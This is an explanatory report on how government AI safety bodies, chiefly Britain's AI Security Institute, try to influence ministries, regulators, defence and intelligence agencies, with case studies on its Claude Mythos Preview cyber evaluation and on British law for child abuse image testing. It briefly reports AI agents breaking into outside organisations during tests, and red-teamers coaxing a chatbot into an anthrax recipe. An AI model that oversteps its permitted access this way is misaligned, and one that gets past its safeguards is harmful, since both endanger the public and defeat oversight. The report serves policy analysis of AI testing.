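# How AI safety bodies influence ministries, defence departments and intelligence agencies

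## Who controls AI policy in government, and what a body without authority can do

An AI safety body is a government office that tests advanced AI models or advises on their risks. Names vary by country (safety institute, security institute, standards centre), but the work varies less. Britain founded its own in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up similar organisations.

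Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself as a research organisation. Its staff test models before developers release them, look for ways to make models safer, and brief policymakers in Britain and allied governments, on a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart (the US centre) belongs to NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The phrase "Super Intelligence" comes from a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

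Such a body produces knowledge. Suppose its testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks with little human help. They can tell a minister and the developer, which may or may not fix the fault, but only other offices can take the model out of hospitals, stop its sale abroad or prosecute the person who misuses it. UK AISI cannot even make companies hand over models for testing, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and depends on the companies' goodwill. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to the US centre.

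Moving a body closer to the head of government does not by itself change this. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new British prime minister, broke up the science department that had housed UK AISI. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, telecoms and online safety went to the culture department, science to the business department, and UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing four months after the move, describe an institute that still had no power of compulsion.

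### The levers and their holders

A policy lever is a legal or practical power that changes how people build, sell or use AI. Seven of them matter most here.

| Lever | Usual holder in Britain | Usual holder in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The department that buys | The department that buys |
| Export controls | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Commerce Department |
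| Criminal law and policing | Home Office, Ministry of Justice, police, prosecutors | Justice Department; the states |
| Sector licensing | Regulators for health, transport, energy and so on | Agencies such as the car-safety and medicines regulators |
| Military doctrine | Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | The Pentagon |
| Classification and intelligence | Intelligence agencies and their ministers | Director of national intelligence, the agencies, the Pentagon |
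| Budget | Treasury and Parliament | White House budget office and Congress |

A department that buys AI uses the procurement contract to set which tests the supplier must pass and which uses the supplier may forbid. These contracts can be large. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for integration work on its War Data Platform. An AI safety body may propose a test for such a contract, but only the Pentagon's contracting officials can include it.

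Export controls require a firm to get permission before it sends listed technology abroad. In 2026, the Commerce Department used these controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. The US centre is part of the same department, but Transformer describes the centre's role in the decision as peripheral.

In criminal law, legislators define the offence while police and prosecutors choose the cases. The US Department of Justice set up its own task force on AI in October 2026. According to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a note by the law firm Bracewell, the task force's jobs include recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on when to prosecute.

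Sector licensing covers the permissions and standards that a regulator sets for one industry. The American car-safety agency shows how much difference it makes when the tester also has regulatory authority. Its staff crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and then set national safety standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with AI. The US centre can run the equivalent of crash tests, but it cannot set equivalent standards.

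The Pentagon writes its own military doctrine, the principles by which armed forces train and fight. Its AI office, which took the name Super Intelligence Office in November, supports what the department calls an "SI-First" military. Civilian testers can inform decisions about whether commanders should rely on a model in a given kind of operation, but they have no part in making those decisions.

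The US centre chairs TRAINS, a taskforce in which defence, intelligence, energy, health and other agencies test AI models for national security risks. One member is the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, which can restrict who reads information by classifying it. The centre cannot declassify that information, even though it chairs the taskforce.

Budget, the last item in the table, determines how many testers a body can have. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for UK AISI, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The US centre has an allocation of $10 million a year. Transformer reports that when members of a House committee tried in June to add money to a bill on the centre, the appropriations committee had already set a limit of $20 million.

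### From information to command

Direct authority is the legal power to order another department to act or to stop. A body with no standing at all learns of a decision from the newspapers. There are several levels between these two.

A right to information comes first, though it can be limited. Under the memorandum behind the Justice Department's task force, prosecutors should notify the task force before they seek charges in cases involving AI, but only "from time to time" and when it asks. Information lets a body prepare its case but does not oblige anyone to hear it.

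A consultation right creates that moment, because the department has to hear the body before it decides. Lawyers have studied this step because governments often give several agencies overlapping jobs. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that merging agencies will not solve the resulting problems, and focus instead on coordination tools such as legal duties to consult and formal agreements between agencies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the federal government on procedure, based a recommendation on that work. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, collected statutes in which Congress tells agencies to coordinate, and interprets them as a way for Congress to control the executive. On that reading, a consultation right exists mainly for the legislature's benefit, and the body that holds it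 may gain less from it than the wording suggests.

An advisory body's influence then depends heavily on whether the department must respond to its advice. Officials who only have to listen can ignore it. If they owe a reasoned reply, they must put their disagreement on record, where legislators, judges and reporters can challenge it. US federal law requires the transportation secretary to reply in this way to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. A duty to reply leaves the decision with the department but exposes it to more criticism if it decides badly.

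The holder of a veto can block a decision but can't make one. The White House office that reviews regulations comes close to having a veto, because an executive order requires agencies to submit their significant rules to it, and it checks them against the president's priorities. The power to command is stronger than a veto. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and asked for a review of every department's cyber defences, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. UK AISI could have suggested these steps but had no authority to order them.

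A right is also more secure in a statute than in a ministerial memo, because a minister can withdraw the memo but only a legislature can repeal the statute. Transformer notes that no statute underpins the US centre's present tasks, which include coordinating other agencies on AI risk. In June 2026 a House panel advanced a bill that would put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would protect the centre from abolition by a hostile administration, but would not oblige the Pentagon to take its advice.

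### Three tactics and what they cost

A body without a veto has to persuade those who make the decisions. The closest academic study of this position is *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2014), which examines offices that an agency houses to protect a value other than its main mission, such as civil rights inside a security department. Their staff advise but do not run operations. In the working-paper version, Schlanger (2013) warned against taking the effect of such offices for granted, because someone has to produce and maintain both their influence and their commitment. An office can keep one and lose the other, for example by giving up its principles so that officials keep listening. AI safety bodies are in an even weaker position, because they are usually outside the department they hope to change.

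Internal negotiation means seeking influence inside government, through committees, shared staff, briefings, agreements and appeals to the head of government. It is quick, takes few resources and reaches officials before they commit themselves in public. But staff who brief in confidence cannot easily publish the same warning later and expect another invitation, and because outsiders see none of this work, the body struggles to show at budget time that it achieved anything. Working closely with officials can also make a body less independent. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials of the US centre would move there. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre now reported informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the ABC News story fear that the centre's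 findings will be softened to suit the technology industry, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could be right.

In a coalition, a body joins with other departments, legislators, companies, foreign partners or campaign groups. There is some evidence that a broad coalition helps. Grossmann's *How bureaucrats make good policy* reports the political scientist Maraam Dwidar's finding that US agencies change draft rules in response to comments from interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions of diverse organisations. Those groups were outside government and commenting on published drafts, so the finding applies only loosely to one government office lobbying another. Partners also want something in return, and they can leave. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, which is useful but awkward because the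 centre tests OpenAI's models. UK AISI had little control over its American partners in September 2026, when the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access was restored after 17 days.

Public pressure works through published findings, testimony and the press. It is the only one of the three tactics that can sway a department whose leaders have already refused in private. But it needs permission to publish, which a government can withdraw. The US centre stopped releasing its assessments of models in June 2026, and Transformer reports that the administration told it to stop. Public pressure also needs people willing to campaign. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* attributes the capacity to influence national policy to organised groups. A government laboratory cannot campaign in its own name,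 but it can supply the evidence and hope that others use it. Doing so strains its relations with the officials it embarrasses and, if it tests by invitation, with the companies as well.

### Why security agencies are harder to move

All of this is more difficult when the target is a defence department or an intelligence agency.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason why outside bodies find intelligence agencies harder to influence than civilian regulators. A transport regulator publishes its crash data, so an outside body can check the regulator's reasoning and later see whether anything changed. An intelligence agency does not have to confirm that it uses a particular model, so the body cannot tell what to object to, and reporters and most legislators cannot help. If the agency does take the body's advice, nobody outside will find out.

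Security agencies also have their own experts. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that when the US centre set up TRAINS in November 2024, the founding members included the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, each bringing its own specialists and equipment. A ministry that has never tested an advanced model may accept the AI safety body's findings about what the model can do, but the NSA can repeat the test and rely on its own result. Security agencies can also rely on their own lawyers to interpret the limits on their work, often in documents that outsiders never read. The difference from other departments is one of degree, since the National Institutes of Health also joined TRAINS and a health ministry has plenty of scientists.

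Influence also depends on access to the head of government. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president, the treasury secretary and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official to whom the department's AI office reports (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). A civilian tester who wanted to go over the Pentagon's head would therefore be appealing, in part, to a group that includes a senior Pentagon official.

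Finally, a national security exclusion may keep military, defence or intelligence uses of AI outside a statute or a regulator's remit, as the one in the European Union's AI Act does. Any consultation right that the statute grants then does not apply to those uses.

Security agencies still care about good tests. They want to know whether a model could help a terrorist build a weapon, and the AI safety body largely shares that interest, which is probably why TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Conflicts arise when a finding bears on an agency's own use of AI.

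### How to tell whether a body had influence

A department that does what a body recommended may have had other reasons. Four questions help to establish whether the advice had an effect, and every case needs all of them. What did the department intend before the body gave its advice? What changed, and when? Did officials cite the advice as a reason in documents from the time? What else could have caused the change?

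On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Their central judgement, which they called highly uncertain, was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The next day Burnham read that conclusion to a committee of MPs and had the letter published. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety through the G20.

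The timing fits, and the documentary evidence is as strong as such evidence gets, since Downing Street's own statement cites the institute. The evidence on earlier intentions is mixed. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times, which described AI as "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July. But his government created an AI taskforce that month, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) shows that in mid-October ministers were already considering stronger legal protection against AI that escapes human control.

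Two other events could plausibly explain Burnham's decision to set up the committee. The attack on the work and pensions department had taken services offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. A commentator quoted in The Week credits both the attack and the letter, which seems about right. The letter very likely shaped what Burnham said, but it is much harder to know whether he would have set up the committee without it. A record of his plans from mid-November would be better evidence on that question than later praise for the institute.

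Bodies often offer a simpler measure, the share of their recommendations that departments accept, but it can mislead badly. Suppose a body sends a transport ministry 20 recommendations on driverless buses and the ministry accepts 18, or 90 per cent. The ministry's own draft plan, written a month earlier, already contained 15 of them. Of the three new ideas it accepted, a court ruling required one anyway, so the body changed only two things. Now suppose another body makes 20 recommendations that appear in nobody's plan, and the ministry accepts eight. Its acceptance rate is 40 per cent, but it may have changed eight things. Ranking the two by acceptance rate would put them in the wrong order, and would give the second body a reason to find out what is already in the ministry's drafts and recommend that.

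The count can also understate the body's influence. Officials who expect criticism sometimes amend a draft before the critic has written anything, so a few of those 15 planned measures may have been in the plan because the body existed. Only papers or testimony from inside the ministry could show whether this happened.

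## Britain's AI Security Institute and the departments that use its tests

UK AISI is a good test case for those four questions. It has had close links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence agencies, and in April 2026 it published a test result that ministers and regulators took up within days.

At the time of that test, the institute was a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that it had no regulatory power and that companies did not tell its researchers how they had trained their models. But its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. Leung could therefore take a finding to Downing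 Street, and a sceptical GCHQ official could ask Beaumont, a former colleague, how far to trust it.

This influence depends on who holds the jobs. Leung gave up both her jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, and the Cabinet Office promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course" (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November the institute's directors were de Zoete and Burnikell. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July had brought it closer to the centre of government, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

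In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing capacity worth over £1.5 billion. The government had granted it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 equals nearly two years of its £66 million annual budget. Staff below the senior ranks earn at most £145,000, and The Star reports that many staff turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

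GCHQ has its own AI specialists, so a well-paid laboratory elsewhere in government is not automatically useful to it. UK AISI's main attraction is its early access to models. It has also run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare new models directly with earlier ones. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out this second advantage in *That Mythos moment*.

### The change of name in 2025

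On 14 February 2025 the science department renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and work more closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises businesses and the public on cyber defence. It also set up a team on criminal misuse. The department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

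The security remit may have given the institute access to the security agencies. Dstl wants to know whether a model can break into a network, and has little reason to care whether a chatbot is fair to job applicants. Later events fit this explanation. The institute and the NCSC published joint advice on AI and cyber defence in 2026, and by October they were working together on how to respond when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) cause a serious incident. But the institute had been testing cyber skills for more than a year before it changed its name, and the agencies may have wanted those results regardless of the name. Showing that the name made the difference would require evidence that the agencies had avoided working with the institute before the change.

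The other reading is that the institute narrowed its agenda to suit its new partners. The research examples it has published include cyber misuse, safeguards, control of AI systems and the influence of AI on people's views, but none concerns discrimination. A model that wrongly refused thousands of benefit claims would fall outside most of what it lists. Still, the list is wider than the word "security" suggests, as it also includes alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as their makers intend) and ways to make society more resilient as AI use spreads.

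Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that UK AISI might investigate the dangers of using advanced AI in defence, where a model can introduce cyber weaknesses and an adversary may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train it. But she feared that such systems would be cleared before they were ready, after only "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny". She wanted evaluation for safety-critical uses to be independent of industry partnerships.

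This objection is more serious than the complaint about scope because it concerns the tests' purpose. A laboratory that helps the defence ministry adopt AI may have excellent access to the ministry but no say in whether adoption is wise. UK AISI is vulnerable to this objection because it depends on AI companies for access and recruited several of its leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has taken some care over conflicts of interest (Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined, at considerable cost to himself), but companies can still decide whether to give it access to their next models.

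### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. People disagreed about how far to believe this, and governments wanted independent verification. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement.

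The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of exercise the testers used. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them.

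Each of these challenges tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack chains many steps and can fail at any of them. A model that got each step right 96 times in 100 would complete a chain of 32 independent steps only about 27 per cent of the time. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to take 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

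Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The small sample does not weaken the main finding that a model could do this at all.

The test conditions matter more. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked security tools that companies often have, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure reveals little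 about its skill with industrial systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a newer version of Mythos later completed both ranges.

UK AISI could not count on repeating the exercise with every new model. In a letter published in September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By 12 October the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was confident this would continue, but that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

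### Who acted on the result, and who credited it

Neither the institute's post nor the ministers' later letter names the officials whom the testers briefed before publication, but the institute had close links to ministers. It belonged to the department of the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and Leung was advising Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Two days after the results came out, Kendall and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told business leaders in their letter *AI cyber threats* (2026) that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Such a letter takes time to clear, so the two ministers very probably had the findings before the public did.

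The ministers asked companies to have their boards discuss cyber risk regularly, to obtain Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate of basic security), and to follow the NCSC's advice and join its free warning service. They acknowledged that the government already recommended these measures against ordinary attacks. The evaluation gave them a reason to write that week but had little effect on their advice.

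The letter also left out the institute's caveats, including that the simulated network had no defenders. Kendall and Jarvis cited UK AISI for their statement that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The Decoder reports that the institute's February estimate was 4.7 months and covered only cyber capabilities. The ministers may have had a newer figure, since Mythos Preview had exceeded the February trend, but the institute did not know whether that was a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

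On 21 April the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to the operators of essential services it oversees. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) cited the evaluation and the ministers' letter. She told the operators to assess the risks from frontier AI and take appropriate action in line with their existing security duties, and said Ofcom would contact them to check their progress. Of all the responses that cite UK AISI, this one comes closest to using a policy lever because, although it created no new duty, a regulator was telling companies how to apply the duties they already had.

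She described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas the ministers had written "substantially". The institute had reported continued improvement on the capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks, so each description has some basis in the results.

Several other measures followed the test but were not attributed to it. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published a letter in the Financial Times at the same time as the ministers' letter, urging organisations to raise their basic security standards, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The NCSC has its own experts and had already worked with UK AISI on the subject, so the timing of his letter does not show what prompted it.

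On 22 April Jarvis invited companies to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge and announced £90 million over three years to strengthen cyber defences, especially those of smaller businesses. The UK government press release mentions the ministers' letter but not the institute. The pledge repeats most of the letter's requests. It was part of a National Cyber Action Plan on which officials had already consulted more than 500 organisations, which they are unlikely to have done in the two weeks since Anthropic's announcement. Officials were therefore probably preparing the pledge and the funding before anyone in government had seen the Mythos results, though the results may have helped Jarvis present both measures as urgent.

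The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement on 15 May. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, to fix vulnerabilities faster and to prepare for attacks through their suppliers. The body of the statement, which the FCA published, refers firms to the NCSC as the country's technical authority on cyber security and does not name UK AISI. A note says the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless reads it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to interpret the existing rules.

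The three authorities also went further than UK AISI had, writing that the cyber capabilities of current models were already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve. The institute's published tests support a narrower claim about speed and about undefended networks. The authorities may have had private briefings from the institute, advice from the NCSC, information from the companies or a mixture of these. The public record supports giving UK AISI at most partial credit for the statement.

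Ministers would probably have warned businesses in April even without the test. Anthropic had declared the model too dangerous to release, and OpenAI announced a larger programme of restricted access to its own cyber tools the night before the letter. But without the test, Kendall and Jarvis would have been repeating a company's claim about its own product, which sceptics could have dismissed as marketing. The evaluation allowed them to vouch for the claim themselves and gave Black a government source to cite. The institute probably made the warning stronger and may have made it quicker, but there is little sign that it changed a rule or a department's plans.

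Its later gains are harder to attribute, because any chancellor would have had reason to spend money on AI security by then. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Treasury used the October Budget to add the £120 million for UK AISI, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will look for weaknesses in the nation's networks. AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken into outside organisations during tests. Six days before the Budget, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

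In October, ministers were considering legal protection against uncontrolled AI, a risk the AI Security Institute studies. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

### The Ministry of Defence and GCHQ

No public example has turned up of the Ministry of Defence crediting UK AISI for a change in its doctrine, purchasing or use of AI, or of GCHQ crediting it for a change in its intelligence work. Classified papers may contain one. UK AISI and Dstl have agreed to work together, but that is not evidence that the ministry did anything differently afterwards.

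The NCSC is the part of GCHQ where the institute's work is easiest to see. Shortly before the Mythos results came out, the two bodies published a joint post on how cyber defenders could prepare for frontier AI and use it. Ofcom's letter told operators to follow a recent NCSC note on why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI, and the note it linked to appears to be that joint post. If so, the companies' regulator expected them to follow advice that UK AISI helped to write. The institute could not have achieved this without the NCSC's standing as the recognised authority and Ofcom's power to supervise.

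In October the NCSC, the institute and the culture department, which had taken over part of cyber policy, began developing ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The Cabinet Office said such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments have planned for. The institute is helping to design the procedure, which puts it in a better position than if it commented after officials had settled it. The public may never see the drafts that would show whether its advice changed the procedure.

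All the known cooperation concerns attacks by other people or accidents with other people's AI. It helps GCHQ and the NCSC do what they already want to do. A harder test of influence would come if UK AISI found a model unfit for a task that the armed forces or an intelligence agency had already assigned to it. Nothing public shows that UK AISI has made such a finding about a British agency, or that an agency has acted on one.

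### Work that outsiders cannot see

The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A reporter watched the institute's staff use thousands of automated prompts to make a chatbot produce a recipe for anthrax, and publishing those prompts would give the method to anyone who wanted the recipe. Companies are also more likely to lend an unreleased model to testers who report its faults privately first. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, said that companies try to fix the problems and then report back.

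The secrecy makes claims about influence difficult to check, and publishing more test results would only partly help. Outsiders can already read the findings the institute chooses to publish, and they can examine some of its methods because it releases much of its testing software and has described the 32-step range in a paper. But to learn whether a finding changed a decision at the Ministry of Defence, they would need the ministry's papers from before and after the briefing, which the institute has no authority to release.

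The information that becomes public is also a biased sample. Ministers like to cite tests that support a warning they want to give, and the institute's letter of November 2026 came out because Burnham asked for it. If the Ministry of Defence ignored an unwelcome finding, neither side would have much reason to announce it. If GCHQ stopped using a model because of the institute's advice, that would stay secret too. The public record would look much the same in both cases, so it cannot support a confident claim that the institute has transformed the security agencies or that they take no notice of it.

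Some checks would not require publishing anything dangerous. The institute could report each year how many recommendations it made to each department, how many the department was not already planning to carry out, and how many the department adopted. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, could check a sample of those figures against the agencies' own files.

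## Two British laws: testing for child abuse images and the missing frontier AI bill

Legislation is easier for the public to trace than intelligence work because the British government publishes its bills, its amendments and its ministers' reasons for both. These records allow a comparison of two proposals that bear on UK AISI's work. The first, a power to let testers check whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images, became law less than six months after ministers announced it. The second was a bill to impose duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models, which the government promised in July 2024 and had still not published by the end of November 2026.

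### When the test is a crime

Making or possessing a child abuse image is a crime in Britain even if no real child appears in it. A developer can test whether its model gives dangerous medical advice by asking it questions and reading the answers, but a tester whose prompt got past the safeguards against child abuse images would commit an offence. Most companies therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister in the Lords, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

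The Home Office had started on the wider problem before UK AISI's criminal misuse team could have had much say. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, introduced the Crime and Policing Bill on 25 February 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The science department had announced the team eleven days earlier. The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025) shows that by April the bill had a clause on AI tools built to generate child abuse images. By November that part of the bill also let ministers authorise tests to investigate such tools, according to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025).

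On 12 November 2025 ministers replaced this testing power with a wider one, which would give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. It would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children.

### What the two departments accepted

The Home Office and the science department have not published their discussions, but the result shows roughly what each accepted. The Home Office agreed to let private companies lawfully create material that it normally wants people imprisoned for making. In return, it kept tight control. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, suspend the authorisation and charge the tester a fee. According to the memorandum, an authorised tester might seriously fail to follow the safety rules.

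The science department accepted that developers would need a permit, although a general exemption would have suited developers better. It also gained a say in who receives one. In its press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government promised that the technology secretary and the home secretary would both be able to designate testers. The final text refers only to "the Secretary of State", which in a British statute can mean any secretary of state.

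Nobody else had to give up much, because the provision allows companies to test their models but does not oblige them to. Hanson told the Lords that the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department wanted the defence to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). In the same debate, Lord Hampton supported all the amendments, and Baroness Doocey welcomed the bill's measures but asked whether they would keep pace with the technology. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more, but that is not a reason to vote against a testing power.

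### Who gets the credit

Ministers gave the leading outside role in their announcement to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. They named it as a likely tester, quoted its chief executive and used its figures, but did not mention UK AISI.

The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. But each report is a web page that may hold one image or hundreds, and the number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The share in the most severe legal category rose from 41 to 56 per cent. The charity plainly helped ministers make their case. It welcomed the measure in its statement that day, but the statement does not establish whether the charity first proposed the testing defence.

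In December 2025, UK AISI wrote that it had "helped to shape" the legislation. It was certainly in a position to do so. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who set up the criminal misuse team, told Parliament that the team would "partner directly with the Home Office" (UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*), and child abuse images were among its subjects from the start. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes tests of models that generate images, audio and video, and regular work with the government's serious crime specialists. However, a list of research areas published by the institute described child abuse material only as an emerging area that it was exploring.

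No public document from before 12 November shows what the institute recommended or which words of the amendment came from its staff. The institute most likely gave technical advice on a measure that the Home Office already wanted. The wider scope of the November version may partly reflect that advice, since people who test models know that an ordinary image generator can be as much of a problem as one built for abuse. But the IWF or the companies could also have told the Home Office this.

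The institute's role after the announcement is clearer. It agreed to work with the Home Office on the conditions for testing. These must stop illegal images from leaking, limit what testers do and protect the people who look at the results. With Thorn, a child safety organisation, the institute also published a voluntary protocol for developers and the platforms that host their models. Because the conditions will bind every authorised tester, the institute has more to gain from helping to draft them than from anything it can publish under its own name.

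### A power that nobody seems to have used

The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and its sections on testing came into force two months later. Those sections only let a minister make regulations that create the defence, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. There was no public sign of such regulations by the end of November 2026. Without them, a developer that generates an illegal image to test its own model faces the same legal risk as before.

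The risk may even have grown, because the Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool built to generate child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. That offence was not yet in force in late August. Other parts of the Act took effect on 6 November, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the offence may now be in force too.

UK AISI has no special standing under these provisions. The minister must consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department before making certain regulations, but need not consult the institute. Ofcom and the three intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, have their own defences to the new offence, but the institute's staff do not. They might rely on a defence for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, but they would have to prove it in court. They would be safer with an authorisation,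 which a minister could give to people in any government department, according to the Home Office memorandum.

Burnham's reorganisation in July 2026 may have slowed the regulations, since it broke up one of the two departments that were to share the job. This is a guess, and the regulations might have taken this long anyway because the safeguards are difficult to design.

### The promised bill on frontier models

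The new Labour government first committed to a broader law in the King's Speech of July 2024, saying it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) says a main purpose of the law was to make companies keep their 2023 promises to submit their models for government testing before release. The law would have given UK AISI's requests legal backing.

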